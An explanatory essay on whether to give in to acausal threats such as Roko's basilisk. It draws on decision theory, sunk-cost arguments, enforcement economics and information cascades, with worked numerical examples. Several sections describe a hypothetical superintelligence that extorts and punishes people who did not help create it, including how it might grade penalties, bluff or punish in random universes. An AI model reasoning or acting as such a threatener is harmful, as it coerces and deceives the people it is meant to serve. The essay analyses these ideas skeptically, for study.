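# Whether to comply with an acausal threat when many others are believed to have complied or been punished

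## What an acausal threat is and what the crowd is supposed to change

An acausal threat is a threat that works only because the target and the threatening agent, who are not in contact, reason about each other. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment in which a future artificial intelligence punishes people who knew it might exist and did not do enough to bring it about. Some people who worry about such threats believe that a crowd of others have already complied or been punished for refusing, which seems to make refusing foolish or pointless. Whether this belief can make it rational to comply is a question about both decision theory and group incentives. It is also a question of fact, since the crowd may not exist.

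The threatener is the agent who would punish, and a target is a person deciding whether to do what the threatener wants. Targets who do it are compliers, and those who don't are refusers.

### A threat without a message

In ordinary blackmail, the target learns from a letter that the blackmailer exists, what he wants, and what he will do if he does not get it. The blackmailer finds out whether the target paid. If he carries out the threat, other people may hear of it, which gives his next victim some reason to believe him.

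An acausal threat has none of these channels. *Acausal trade*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the community blog where much of this theory developed, describes two agents who cannot communicate or affect each other and may have no direct evidence that the other exists. One of them may live in the other's future. Neither can count on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement, so each can rely only on a prediction of the other. The entry concerns trade, which benefits both sides. Extortion uses the same mechanism with a penalty in place of a benefit. *Is acausal extortion possible?*, a question that a newcomer posted to LessWrong, defines acausal extortion as one agent applying a negative incentive that influences a second agent when the second models the first.

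LessWrong's page on the basilisk uses two agents, Alice and Bob, to explain how a demand that nobody sends could influence someone. Alice lives before Bob, a program that will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she doesn't. She knows this because she has read his source code. If she is also certain that he will exist one day, she seems to have a reason to leave the money, even though he has never asked her for it.

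The example has to give Alice a great deal of knowledge. If Bob cared only about the effects of his own acts, he would have no reason to punish her, because her choice would already be made by the time he ran, and punishing her would use up resources without changing anything. Alice could see from the code that he would not punish her. The threat has force only if Bob treats his decision as tied to Alice's prediction of it and Alice can tell that he does.

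### Roko's argument

On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko applied this reasoning to advanced AI. His target was a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded the site, that a safe superintelligence should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", or roughly what people would want on fuller reflection. Stuart Armstrong had already introduced the idea of acausal blackmail in a post that March, according to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, which is often critical of LessWrong.

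Roko's argument starts by supposing that a benevolent superintelligence comes into being and has no rivals. Every day before it arrived, people died whom it could have saved, so it would prefer to have arrived sooner. More money for work on existential risks, the dangers that could end humanity, would have made its arrival earlier or more likely. It may therefore have precommitted to punishing those who could have given the money and did not, which means it bound itself in advance to do so even if it might later prefer not to. This would be meant to make donors in 2010 expect the punishment and give more.

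Only potential donors who knew about existential risks and gave less than all of their disposable income were at risk. Roko imagined that people who ignored the subject would enjoy a world of plenty, while perhaps the less generous half of those already trying to help would suffer. He also noticed that donors who gave more out of fear would become more likely targets by thinking that way. The AI could punish simulations of donors who had died in the meantime, but that part of the argument works only on people who regard a copy's suffering as their own.

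Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI with this goal. Other users did not generally accept his arguments (Bensinger, 2015, *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*).

In later versions, the AI is no longer benevolent. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* (2026), by the LessWrong user Horosphere, considers any superintelligence that wants to exist in as many possible worlds as it can and punishes people according to how little they tried to bring it about. Such an AI might scan the internet for evidence of people who had thought about it and defied it. It might also simulate roughly average human minds having the same thoughts, or whole classes of people in similar positions. Only the case of whole classes gives the crowd some relevance to the argument, because the AI would then be responding to how a certain kind of person decides, and any single target would be just one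 example of that kind.

### Why present belief matters

An acausal threat can influence only people who take it seriously. Someone who has never heard of the basilisk has no estimate of what it would do, so it can't change how they act. Nor can it influence someone who has heard of it but thinks it absurd. Roko therefore expected the AI to single out people who had thought about his argument, because they would have a better chance of simulating its reasoning, as Alice simulates Bob's.

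Knowing the argument may not be enough to put someone within reach of the threat, though. In an angry reply to Roko's post, which LessWrong reproduces, Yudkowsky wrote that a distant blackmailer has a motive to follow through only if people think about it in sufficient detail, and he doubted that anyone had done so. Raemon similarly argues in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) that a conditional deal with a superintelligence would require simulating it at high resolution, and that vaguely imagining some future AI doesn't meet that requirement. If that is right, far fewer people are within reach of the threat than fear it.

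The threatener's gain depends on belief too. Once the AI exists, people have already donated or not, so punishing those who didn't brings in nothing. The AI can gain from a policy of punishment only through people who expected it and donated beforehand. If nobody took the threat seriously, the policy would earn nothing, and carrying out the punishments would still use resources. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2014 that the threatener would therefore prefer to have people believe in the punishment and then not carry it out.

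Someone can understand the argument, find it plausible and still refuse, in which case the threatener gets nothing from them. Whether punishing refusers is worthwhile must then depend on how many of the people the threat reaches give in, so a target who wants to know how real the danger is has a reason to ask what everyone else is doing.

### Three appeals to the crowd

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* is a recent and unusually explicit appeal to the crowd. It argues that many people find the basilisk deeply disturbing, that a significant proportion remain disturbed after reading the arguments against it, and that some of them seem likely to act on their fear. Since the argument is simple and applies to everyone in a position to consider it, no one can easily claim to be outside the group. The post allows that an equally large group may have decided never to comply. It compares the situation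 to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by giving in, whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if they all held out.

Several different worries run together here, and they call for different answers.

One is that *others have already suffered losses*. A target may believe that thousands of people have given their savings to the threatener's cause, or that thousands have suffered for refusing, and may feel that it would be wrong or reckless to stand apart from them. Those losses are sunk costs, which no available option can recover. The same belief can also serve as evidence that the threat is genuine, because the target may reason that so many people would not have given up their savings for nothing. That reasoning has to be judged separately from any feeling about waste.

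Another worry is that *what is done cannot be changed, including my own past refusal*. The post addresses readers who learned that they should have precommitted against blackmail only when it was too late to be certain that doing so would work, and who wonder whether trying to ignore the basilisk now only worsens their position. Horosphere describes a similar experience in a comment, having uneasily dismissed the basilisk on causal grounds before learning about functional decision theory and finding that the argument made sense. A person with that history may suspect that the threatener has already counted the earlier refusal against them. It is less clear whether this should push them toward complying, since complying now achieves nothing if the punishment is settled but may still help if it is not.

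The remaining worry is that so many people comply that one person's refusal makes no difference. The usual case for refusing is that blackmailers lose their incentive when people do not give in. But one refuser among thousands of compliers can hardly remove that incentive, so that person would seem to risk the punishment for no benefit to anyone. *Is acausal extortion possible?* contains a variant in which the crowd consists of copies of oneself. The post argues that nobody can commit with complete certainty to ignoring blackmail, so among a vast number of copies in other branches of the universe some will give in, and their compliance may be enough to make the blackmail worthwhile.

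### How the decision theories differ

These worries look different depending on how one thinks a rational person should choose. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent stands before a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. Before leaving, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

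Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. The agent can't now change what is in box B, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever it contains. The causal decision theorist therefore takes both, and typically leaves with $1,000 because the predictor will usually have foreseen this.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act she would most like to learn she had chosen. If she learned that she had taken only box B, she could be 99% confident of finding the million there, so her expected payoff would be $990,000. If she learned that she had taken both boxes, her expected payoff would be only $11,000, so she should take only box B.

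Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators that give the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. If her procedure selects one box, the predictor's model very probably did too, and box B is very probably full, so she takes one box.

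EDT and FDT agree in this case for different reasons. An evidential decision theorist gives weight to any correlation between her act and the state of the world, while someone following FDT gives weight only to correlations that arise because something else runs or models her decision procedure.

Updateless choice goes a step further. The agent follows the policy that would have looked best before its present evidence arrived, even when that evidence favours another act. The cryptographer Wei Dai developed the best-known theory of this kind, which LessWrong describes as choosing a mapping from observations to actions rather than a single action. Suppose box B were made of glass, and the predictor filled it only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind even on seeing the million. An updateless agent who sees the million still leaves the $1,000, because agents with that policy are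 the ones who find the box full. Nobody has yet fully formalised the theory.

An acausal threat resembles Newcomb's problem, with the threatener in roughly the predictor's role and a punishment in place of the million dollars. But the agent in Newcomb's problem knows that the predictor exists and how accurate she is, while the target of an acausal threat has to guess whether the threatener exists and how accurate it is. A crowd also adds other people facing the same choice, who are absent from Newcomb's problem. Some of them may be correlated choosers, people who make the same decision because they reason the same way, without influencing one another. A causal decision theorist takes their decisions as given, whereas someone following FDT treats her own decision as in effect settling theirs.

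### A numerical example

The arguments are easier to compare in a made-up case where one threatener faces 1,000 targets. A target loses 5 if it complies, 100 if it refuses and is punished, and nothing if it refuses and is left alone. The threatener gains 10 from each target that complies and loses 2 for each refuser it punishes.

| What happens with one target | Result for the target | Result for the threatener |
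|---|---|---|
| The target complies | −5 | +10 |
| The target refuses and the threatener punishes | −100 | −2 |
| The target refuses and the threatener does nothing | 0 | 0 |

The targets' losses and the threatener's gains are measured on separate scales, so a loss of 10 does not cancel a gain of 10. The figures don't specify how many of the 1,000 comply, what each target believes about the others, or whether the threatener would really spend the 2.

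## Sunk costs and a past that cannot be changed

Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 targets in the example have already complied, and that the threatener has punished 50 refusers. The compliers have lost 3,000 in total and the 50 refusers 5,000. Nothing an undecided target does can return any of that 8,000, however overwhelming she may find the figures. Even if she cared about every other target's losses as much as her own, she would subtract the same 8,000 from both of her options, and the difference between them would stay the same.

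This is the standard argument against counting sunk costs. Economists define the cost of an action as whatever a person gives up by choosing it. Steele (1996) explains that only avoidable costs should therefore count, and these always lie in the future.

In *Sunk Costs*, Bass sets out the reasoning in more detail before criticising it. A couple have paid a non-refundable $100 deposit for a weekend at a resort, and halfway there they realise they would enjoy themselves more at home. A second couple are in the same position, with the same preferences and the same amount of money left, but they paid no deposit and started with $100 less. The second couple should clearly turn back. The first couple face the same options with the same prospects, so they should too.

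Two targets both think that complying would remove a 2% chance of punishment. One believes that 600 others have complied, and the other has no opinion about anyone else. For each of them, refusing has an expected loss of 2 and complying has a certain loss of 5, so both should refuse. If the news about the 600 leads the first target to raise her estimate to 8%, complying becomes the better option for her. Her reason is then the higher estimate, and she would have the same reason if something unrelated to the 600 had raised it. The others' compliance should raise her estimate only if it is evidence that she is more likely to be punished for refusing.

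### The 5% threshold

Let *r* be the chance that the threatener punishes the target if she refuses, and *c* the chance that it punishes her if she complies. Her expected loss is 100*r* if she refuses and 5 + 100*c* if she complies. Under causal decision theory, she should therefore comply only if complying lowers her risk of punishment by more than five percentage points (*r* − *c* > 0.05).

If compliers are completely safe, this only requires the risk from refusing to be above 5%. But a target who thinks punishment is 30% likely may still have no causal reason to comply, because she expects complying to lower the risk only to 27%, a drop of 3 percentage points.

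The same calculation applies to someone who has been paying for years. Suppose her payments have reduced her risk from 10% to 3%, and the threatener wants another 5. The new payment can remove at most three percentage points of risk, so it isn't worth 5. Her earlier payments may have been sensible, but they have made the next one less worthwhile.

### Someone who has already refused for years

Suppose a person understood the threat ten years ago and has refused to comply ever since. Like some of the readers Horosphere addresses, she worries that the threatener already counts her refusal against her.

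Suppose the threatener punishes everyone who has ever knowingly refused, whatever they do afterwards. If someone has already refused, complying now raises her loss from 100 to 105 if she is going to be punished, and from 0 to 5 if she isn't. She does worse by complying whether she puts the chance of punishment at 1% or 99%, so becoming more certain of punishment gives her more to fear but no more reason to comply.

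It can still feel as though complying would help. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* describes a choice that produces a similar feeling. You can take either of two boxes with identical contents. Yesterday a predictor put $100 in each box if she foresaw that you would take the left one, and $10 in each if she foresaw that you would take the right. You are certain that she was correct. Taking the left box would be good news, because it would show that both boxes contain $100. But you will get whatever is already there, so under causal decision theory you have no reason to prefer either box.

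Gallow thinks that people who feel drawn to the left box are confusing control over what they have reason to believe with control over how things are. The remedy is to imagine a friend who can see inside the boxes. If you paid $90 to take the left one, your friend would see that you were wasting the money. Someone who knew whom the threatener was going to punish would think the same of a long-time refuser who suddenly began to pay.

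Nothing the refuser does now can causally affect her earlier refusals or anything they have already settled, and the calculation above requires only this. But her present choice could be evidence of what has been settled, as taking the left box is evidence of the $100. The threatener may also have predicted her by modelling how she reasons, so that its prediction depended on the kind of reasoning she is going through now. Either of these could be true even though the past is causally fixed, so the causal point doesn't settle the matter for evidential or functional decision theorists.

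The fact that she can't change her past refusals also doesn't show that her punishment is settled. In the basilisk story the AI doesn't exist yet, so its records could include what she does over the next ten years as well as what she did over the last ten, and this may affect how it responds to her refusals.

### Why a threatener would prefer a graded rule

Suppose instead that the threatener is more lenient with people who comply late. The refuser thinks it will punish her with probability *q*, and she expects that complying now would reduce the punishment from 100 to 40. Complying then saves her 60*q* on average, which is worth the payment of 5 if *q* is above about 8.3%. If complying would reduce the punishment only to 90, *q* would have to be above 50%. With complete forgiveness, the threshold returns to 5%. So the threat can still give her a reason to pay, but punishment usually has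 to seem more likely to her than it would to a newcomer before paying makes sense.

In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974; first published 1970), the economist George Stigler explained why someone enforcing a rule would want harsher penalties for more serious offences. If the state executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, the penalty gives someone who has committed an assault no reason to stop short of murder. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. These penalties lack what Stigler called *marginal deterrence*, the extra discouragement a person faces when moving from a smaller offence to a larger one. To preserve it, the expected penalty has to rise at least as fast as the offender's expected gain.

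If the threatener wants 5 every year, each further year of refusing saves the target 5, so the threatener has to add more than 5 in expected punishment to make refusing that year worse than complying. If the target thinks there is only a 10% chance that the punishment will ever come, the threatener has to add more than 50 to the punishment for every year she refuses. A flat penalty of 100 for anyone who has ever refused adds nothing after the first year. A threatener that gave every refuser the worst torment it could devise would have the same problem, because it could not add anything worse. It could perhaps make punishment more likely with each year of refusal instead, since Stigler notes that states pursue repeat offenders more tenaciously.

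The difference could matter a lot to the threatener. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 targets have already refused and all of them reason causally. If the threatener punishes every past refuser, even those who later comply, none of the 400 has a reason to comply, and it loses 800 by punishing them. If it forgives late compliers, and 100 of the 400 comply because they expect this, it gains 1,000 from them and loses 600 by punishing the rest, for a net gain of 400. But complete forgiveness would encourage other targets to delay, so the threatener would probably do best to waive only part of the punishment, and less of it the longer someone had waited.

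Unlike a legislature, an acausal threatener cannot publish its penalties, so a rule that is lenient toward people who comply late would lead them to comply only if they guessed it. Stigler's argument gives a long-time refuser some reason to guess that complying late would help her, because the threatener would do better under that rule. It gives her no reason to think that the threatener exists or would bother to punish anyone.

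Mistakes in punishment would also weaken the threat. Stigler observes that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it narrows the difference between obeying the law and breaking it. An AI working from old and patchy records might punish 12% of refusers and, by mistake, 8% of compliers. Complying would then reduce the risk of punishment by only four percentage points, and a target who knew this would do better to refuse.

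### Sunk costs as a form of self-commitment

Several writers deny that it is always irrational to honour sunk costs, meaning to let them count in a decision for their own sake. Bass objects that the argument about the two couples would also rule out keeping a promise simply because one had made it. In his example, someone makes a promise to a dying person, and nobody else knows about the promise. Breaking it would have no bad consequences, yet most people think it still counts. A target of an acausal threat has made no promise to the threatener, so Bass's objection gives her no reason to comply. She may have promised other people that she would hold out, which would be a reason to refuse.

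Robert Nozick defended honoring sunk costs as a tool for self-control in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, his Tanner Lectures of 1991. Someone who wants to see more plays, but knows that she will feel like staying at home on the night, can buy her tickets in advance. Her reluctance to waste them will then get her out of the house, so buying them early is rational even if the reluctance is irrational.

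Nozick thinks principles work in a similar way. The more effort a person has put into keeping one, the more she loses by breaking it, because if she can't keep this one after so much effort, she has little reason to think she will keep the next. Ten years of refusing can therefore be a reason to go on refusing. He also argues that adopting a principle makes each act stand for all the others of its kind, so someone who gives in once has to expect to give in again. If giving in meant paying 5 a year for the next twenty years, she would lose 100 in total, as much as she would lose from the punishment. Complying then couldn't leave her better off, even if refusing made the punishment certain.

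The same device could also keep someone complying. Nozick suggests deciding which of two conflicting desires is the temptation by looking at what the person prefers most of the time, including afterwards, though other considerations can override this guide. If someone is terrified for one night after reading about the basilisk and untroubled for the rest of the year, complying is the temptation. But someone who has steadily believed in the threat for years might see refusing as the temptation. So Nozick's argument supports refusing only for people who, on the whole, want to refuse.

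He also makes an argument that seems directly relevant to threats. If other people know that you stick to your projects even when it hurts you, they have less reason to threaten you. Brian Weatherson (2004), in *Sunk Costs*, is less impressed by strategic arguments of this kind. He compares them to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one throws his steering wheel out of the window to show that he can't swerve. This can work, but it can become a terrible strategy if circumstances change.

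An acausal threat adds a further difficulty, because the AI can't observe the target's commitment to refuse. Her stubbornness could discourage the AI only through its prediction of her, and that prediction is not an ordinary causal effect of what she does now.

### Information, reputation and money

*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that people often have good reasons to respond to sunk costs, because past spending carries information, affects reputations, and leaves people with less money and time. These effects can all change what a person should expect from her options, so they are compatible with the argument about the two couples.

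People can learn from their own past choices as well as from other people's. *Mnemonomics*, a 2011 paper on sunk costs and memory, presents the sunk cost bias as a way to cope with limited memory, with a past investment standing in for forgotten reasons. Someone who can't remember why she rejected the basilisk ten years ago might reasonably assume she had a good argument. But someone who has complied for ten years could reason the same way, and both would do better to look at the arguments again.

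Doody, in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, argues that people continue failing projects so that they can tell a plausible story in which they never made a bad bet or changed their minds. He thinks this is reasonable for social creatures to want. A person who has given her savings to the threatener's cause might keep giving so that her friends don't think she was fooled. Their good opinion may be worth something to her, but it doesn't make the punishment more likely.

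Doody's account also suggests that the suffering of punished refusers shouldn't make anyone more inclined to comply. In one of his examples, a ticket clerk mistakenly gives you an opera ticket instead of $100 in change. You have lost $100, but you feel little pressure to go to the opera because you never chose to spend the money on it. Likewise, people who were punished for refusing never chose to suffer for the threatener's cause.

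Someone who has already given away most of her savings may find that the next payment hurts her as much as a loss of 20 rather than 5. To be worth making, that payment would have to reduce the risk of punishment by more than twenty percentage points, so having already given so much is a reason to stop.

### Whether complying could redeem what others have suffered

Of the defences of honouring sunk costs, the philosopher Thomas Kelly's bears most directly on the crowd because it concerns other people's sacrifices. In a passage from his 2004 paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), Kelly says that we *redeem* the past efforts of others when we prevent those efforts from having been in vain, for example by finishing a valuable project that they can no longer finish themselves. According to *sunk cost fallacy* (2020), a summary of the paper, he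 thinks a preference for doing so can be rational even in someone who can foresee every consequence of her actions.

A preference like this could tip a close decision. If complying removes only a 2% chance of punishment, it leaves the target 3 worse off on average, but she might still comply if redeeming the compliers' sacrifices were worth more than 3 to her. But it is hard to see how complying would redeem them. Most of the compliers presumably paid to avoid being punished, and her payment doesn't affect whether they succeed. Some may also have wanted to help create a benevolent AI like the one Roko imagined, and her money could help finish that project. Her reason for paying would then be the project's value, which would be a reason to pay even without a threat. If the AI is malicious, its arrival isn't a valuable outcome, and Kelly's argument doesn't apply.

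Complying does even less for the refusers who were punished. Some of them may have held out so that such threats would not be worth making, and a target who complies works against that aim. If anything redeems their suffering, it is another refusal. Kelly has in mind acts that help to bring about what the sacrifice was for, and one refusal does this only to a small degree, since it withholds 10 from a threatener that could collect up to 10,000. Other refusers may simply have thought the threat absurd. They were not making a sacrifice for anything, so it is unclear what there would be to redeem. Weatherson has a similar complaint about Kelly's view in general, that it needs a fuller account of which past actions are worth honouring.

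A person's own years of refusal may give her a better reason to keep refusing. Kauppinen (2020), in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, agrees that honouring genuinely sunk costs is irrational, but argues that a past investment is sunk only if nothing the person can still do would make a noteworthy difference to its value. In one of his examples, a scientist has spent nine years campaigning successfully against a company's cattle feed. The company offers her an excellent job, but taking it would quickly undo her achievement. Kauppinen thinks she has a self-interested reason to decline, apart from any moral one. Similarly, a person who has spent ten years persuading others not to give in to acausal threats could undo some of that work by giving in herself. Someone who refused privately and without much thought would lose less by giving in.

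None of this settles how much weight redemption should have. People once argued that the United States should stay in Vietnam so that its soldiers would not have died in vain, and the obvious reply was that many more people would die if it stayed. Kelly accepts that this may be a good objection to valuing redemption above future lives, but he regards that as a different mistake from honouring a sunk cost. A target who believes that complying would remove a 30% chance of punishment would lose 25 on average by refusing in honour of earlier refusers. She might think that worth doing, but she would first need some reason to believe that the threatener had ever punished anyone.

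## Whether others have really been punished, and what that would show

The AI in Roko's story does not exist yet, so it cannot have punished anyone. A target who believes that many refusers have been punished must be thinking of punishments in the future, in another universe or in a simulation. She can't observe any of these, so she can only reason about what the threatener would do, which depends first of all on what it would gain from punishing them.

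### What the threatener gains by following through

Suppose the threatener now exists, and 600 of its 1,000 targets complied while 400 refused. It has gained 6,000 from the compliers and will keep that whatever it does next. It would lose 800 by punishing the refusers and gain nothing, so if it chooses its acts by their effects, it will punish nobody. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk in his 2014 statement, which LessWrong's page *Roko's basilisk* reproduces.

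Some decision theories would let the threatener punish anyway, which the same page explains with a prisoner's dilemma. Two players get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting normally pays better, but a player who faces an exact copy of herself knows that they will both make the same move. They will therefore get either $10 each or $1 each, so she should cooperate. Bob, the program whose source code Alice has read, is in a similar position. Alice has to go through his reasoning in her head to predict him, so his decision and her prediction should match.

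A threatener in Bob's position can compare whole policies instead of single acts. If 600 targets would comply under a policy of punishing refusers and none under a policy of sparing them, the first policy is worth 5,200 and the second nothing. The threatener might then punish the 400 refusers even though it gains nothing from those acts themselves.

It would do better still if the 600 expected punishment and it then spared everyone, because it would keep the full 6,000. Yudkowsky's second objection starts from this incentive not to follow through. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player's best outcome is to convince the other that she will cooperate if and only if he does, and then defect. Two players can rule this out only if they know a great deal about each other. Yudkowsky thought that two AIs might know enough to do so, but that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a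 victim of this kind of blackmail even if they tried.

In the example, let *k* be the number of compliers who can tell a real threat from a bluff and would refuse a bluffer. A threatener that bluffs loses 10*k* but saves the 800 that punishment would take, so real punishment is worthwhile only if *k* is above 80. If nobody can tell the difference, *k* is zero and every punishment is a waste, even for a threatener that chooses by policy. The other compliers don't justify punishment, however many there are, because they would have complied with a bluffer too.

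The resources needed for punishment are a weaker obstacle than they seem. Horosphere suggests that the AI could save resources by punishing only in a random selection of universes. If each refuser faced a 6% chance of punishment, their expected loss would be 6, still more than the 5 they would lose by complying. The threatener would use only 48 in resources on average, and five targets who could detect a bluff would be enough to make that worthwhile. But if no targets could detect a bluff, it would do better not to punish at all.

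### Whether a simple piece of the reasoning is enough

In a post of April 2026, Horosphere replies that a target doesn't need to know much about the AI, because most of a superintelligent mind has no bearing on whether it punishes a human. The relevant part is the short argument for punishing, which anyone who understands the basilisk has already followed. Horosphere also considers an AI that works through this argument in a sealed-off part of its mind and then ignores the conclusion. Horosphere answers that if the AI can logically discard the argument, the human was wrong to think it sound.

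People can predict some things about minds that outperform their own. A beginner at chess can't foresee a strong program's moves, but she can be fairly sure that it won't give up its queen for a pawn. Two agents may also be able to reach an understanding without detailed simulations. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes Andrew Critch, who argues that simulation is inefficient because one agent would have to simulate the other simulating the first, and so on. He thinks agents out of contact would do better to write short arguments or formal proofs about each other.

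One tool Critch mentions is Payor's lemma, a result in provability logic. Let *x* be the statement that both agents cooperate, and let □*x* mean that *x* is provable. By the lemma, if □(□*x* → *x*) → *x* is provable, then so is *x*. Roughly, if each agent will cooperate once it can prove that a proof of their cooperation would lead to actual cooperation, it follows in a few lines that both cooperate, without either having to run a copy of the other.

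But a proof like this starts from the rules the agents follow. Two programs can get those rules by reading each other's code, but a person who has read about the basilisk has only an argument for punishing. She doesn't know whether that argument determines what the AI does, since an AI that punishes and an AI that bluffs could both have considered it. In answering the bluffing case, Horosphere concedes that the human may have been mistaken but gives her no way to find out.

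The chess comparison also works against the threat. The beginner can predict the program's play because she knows that it is built to win and that queens are valuable. If all a target knows about the threatener is that it wants resources, she should expect it to avoid spending them on punishments that nobody can verify. So the reply shows that a target might need less knowledge than Yudkowsky suggested, but she still seems to lack grounds for expecting punishment.

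### What other people's compliance is evidence of

Suppose a target initially thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the threat is real, meaning that the threatener exists, will punish her if she refuses and will spare her if she complies. She then hears that ten other people have complied. If they did, their compliance shows that they believed in the threat, or at least feared it. Whether it is also evidence that the threat is real, and how strong that evidence is, depends on how much more likely they would be to comply if the threat were real than if it were not.

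Suppose each of the ten was 1.5 times as likely to comply if the threat was real as if it was not, and each had separate evidence. Under Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds by 1.5 for each person. She began with odds of 1 to 999. Ten multiplications by 1.5 raise them to about 57.7 to 999, a probability of about 5.5%. This is just over the 5% at which complying becomes worthwhile in the numerical example. With nine people, the probability would have been about 3.7%, and she should still have refused.

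Suppose instead that the same blog post convinced all ten. Once she knows that it convinced one reader, she should expect it to convince similar readers, whether or not the threat is real. The ten therefore count as one signal, which raises her estimate only to 0.15%, and ten thousand readers of the same post would raise it no further.

| What the target learns | Her odds are multiplied by | Her estimate, starting from 0.1% |
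|---|---|---|
| One person with separate evidence complied | 1.5 | 0.15% |
| Five people with separate evidence complied | 7.6 | 0.75% |
| Ten people with separate evidence complied | 57.7 | 5.5% |
| Ten people complied after reading the same argument | 1.5 | 0.15% |
| Ten people with separate evidence complied and forty others refused | 0.28 | 0.03% |

The last row also assumes that people with separate evidence comply 30% of the time if the threat is real and 20% of the time if it is empty. Each refusal is then slightly reassuring, because people refuse an empty threat 80% of the time and a real one 70% of the time. Ten compliers out of fifty is what she should expect if the threat is empty, so the full record should lower her estimate that it is real to 0.03%. If she hears only about the compliers, because only frightened people write about their decisions, her estimate will rise to 5.5%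 instead.

The compliers seem to have little independent evidence that the threat is real. An acausal threatener sends no messages, so its targets can at most check the reasoning for themselves. If ten decision theorists each worked through the argument from scratch and found it valid, that would be some evidence for it, although they might all share a false assumption. They still wouldn't have learned whether an AI of this kind will ever exist. And someone who complies out of fear might have been just as frightened by an empty threat, in which case her compliance isn't evidence at all.

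A target should treat crowds of unworried people the same way. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Raemon reports knowing of about a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and aren't worried about extortion. Many of them have probably read the same rebuttals, so their lack of worry doesn't count as a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

### How a crowd can form on very little evidence

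The fact that many people have complied might be uninformative even if each of them started with some evidence of her own. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently showed how this can happen among people who all reason well. An *information cascade* begins when a person's best choice, given what she has seen others do, no longer depends on her private information.

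*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with three people, Ann, Bob and Carol. To apply their example to a threat, suppose each person receives a private hint about whether the threat is real, and each hint is right 60% of the time. They decide in turn, and each can see what the earlier people chose but not their hints. They all start at the 5% estimate, where complying and refusing look equally good.

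Ann complies if her hint is alarming and refuses if it is reassuring, so Bob can work out her hint from her choice. Suppose she complies. If Bob's hint is also alarming, he complies too. If it is reassuring, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Carol has now seen Ann and Bob comply, so she knows that Ann's hint was alarming and that Bob's probably was. Together these outweigh a reassuring hint of her own, so she complies whatever her hint is, and nobody can infer her hint from her choice. The fourth person therefore has the same evidence from others as Carol had and also complies, as does everyone after that. A thousand people can end up complying because of one alarming hint and one coin toss.

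Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated in 1992 that if each person's hint is right with probability *p*, the crowd eventually settles on the correct choice with probability *p*(*p* + 1) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²). When *p* is 0.6, this is about 63%, hardly better than the 60% each person could have managed alone. So even if the threat is empty, there is about a 37% chance that nearly everyone will comply. The crowd also forms quickly, with less than a one in a thousand chance that ten people will decide without starting a cascade.

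So a thousand people complying is about 1.7 times as likely if the threat is real as if it isn't (63% against 37%). An outsider who initially gave the threat a 0.1% chance of being real, and who knew how the crowd had formed, should raise her estimate to 0.17%. If she wrongly believed that even ten of the thousand had acted on their own hints, she would raise it to 5.5%.

A cascade can also run towards refusal. If Ann, Bob and Carol had all started at 0.1%, an alarming hint would have raised Ann's estimate only to 0.15%, so she would have refused whatever her hint was, and so would everyone after her. Even a thousand such refusals would not be evidence that the threat is empty.

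People do seem to behave like this when the stakes are high. In their 2021 review, Bikhchandani and colleagues include the case of patients who turned down good kidneys for transplant because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused the same kidneys. Cascades are also fragile. Everyone in a cascade can know that it rests on little evidence, so minor public news may be enough to make the next person consult her own information again. If people comply with an acausal threat because of a cascade, a single good objection could change what later targets do.

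The first people to choose have far more influence than those who choose later, especially if others think they are well informed. In the 2021 review's example, if Ann's information is even slightly better than everyone else's, Bob defers to her at once and the whole crowd relies on her hint alone. People can also easily misread why a prominent person acted. After Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and banned the topic from LessWrong, an anonymous editor of an article about the site inferred that its users believed the argument, and other websites later repeated the claim. *Roko's basilisk* quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that he reacted out of shock that someone would publish an idea they believed to be dangerous, not because he thought Roko was right.

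A target who sees many people doing the same thing also has other explanations to consider. Bikhchandani and colleagues' 1992 paper lists several older explanations of conformity, including a preference for doing what others do and the penalties that groups impose on people who don't. If a target's friends would drop her for refusing to donate, she has an ordinary reason to donate, and an observer could take her compliance as evidence of pressure from her friends.

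### Punishments that nobody has seen

Seeing the threatener punish someone would be much better evidence that the threat is real than seeing someone comply. If only a real threatener could have carried out the punishment, a target who saw it could be certain. She would also have a causal connection to the threatener, so the threatener would be more like an ordinary blackmailer who makes an example of some victims to intimidate the rest.

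A target who believes in these punishments has usually inferred them. She reasons that the AI would punish refusers, that many people have refused, and therefore that many people suffer for it. She can't use their suffering as evidence that the AI punishes refusers, because that was one of her premises.

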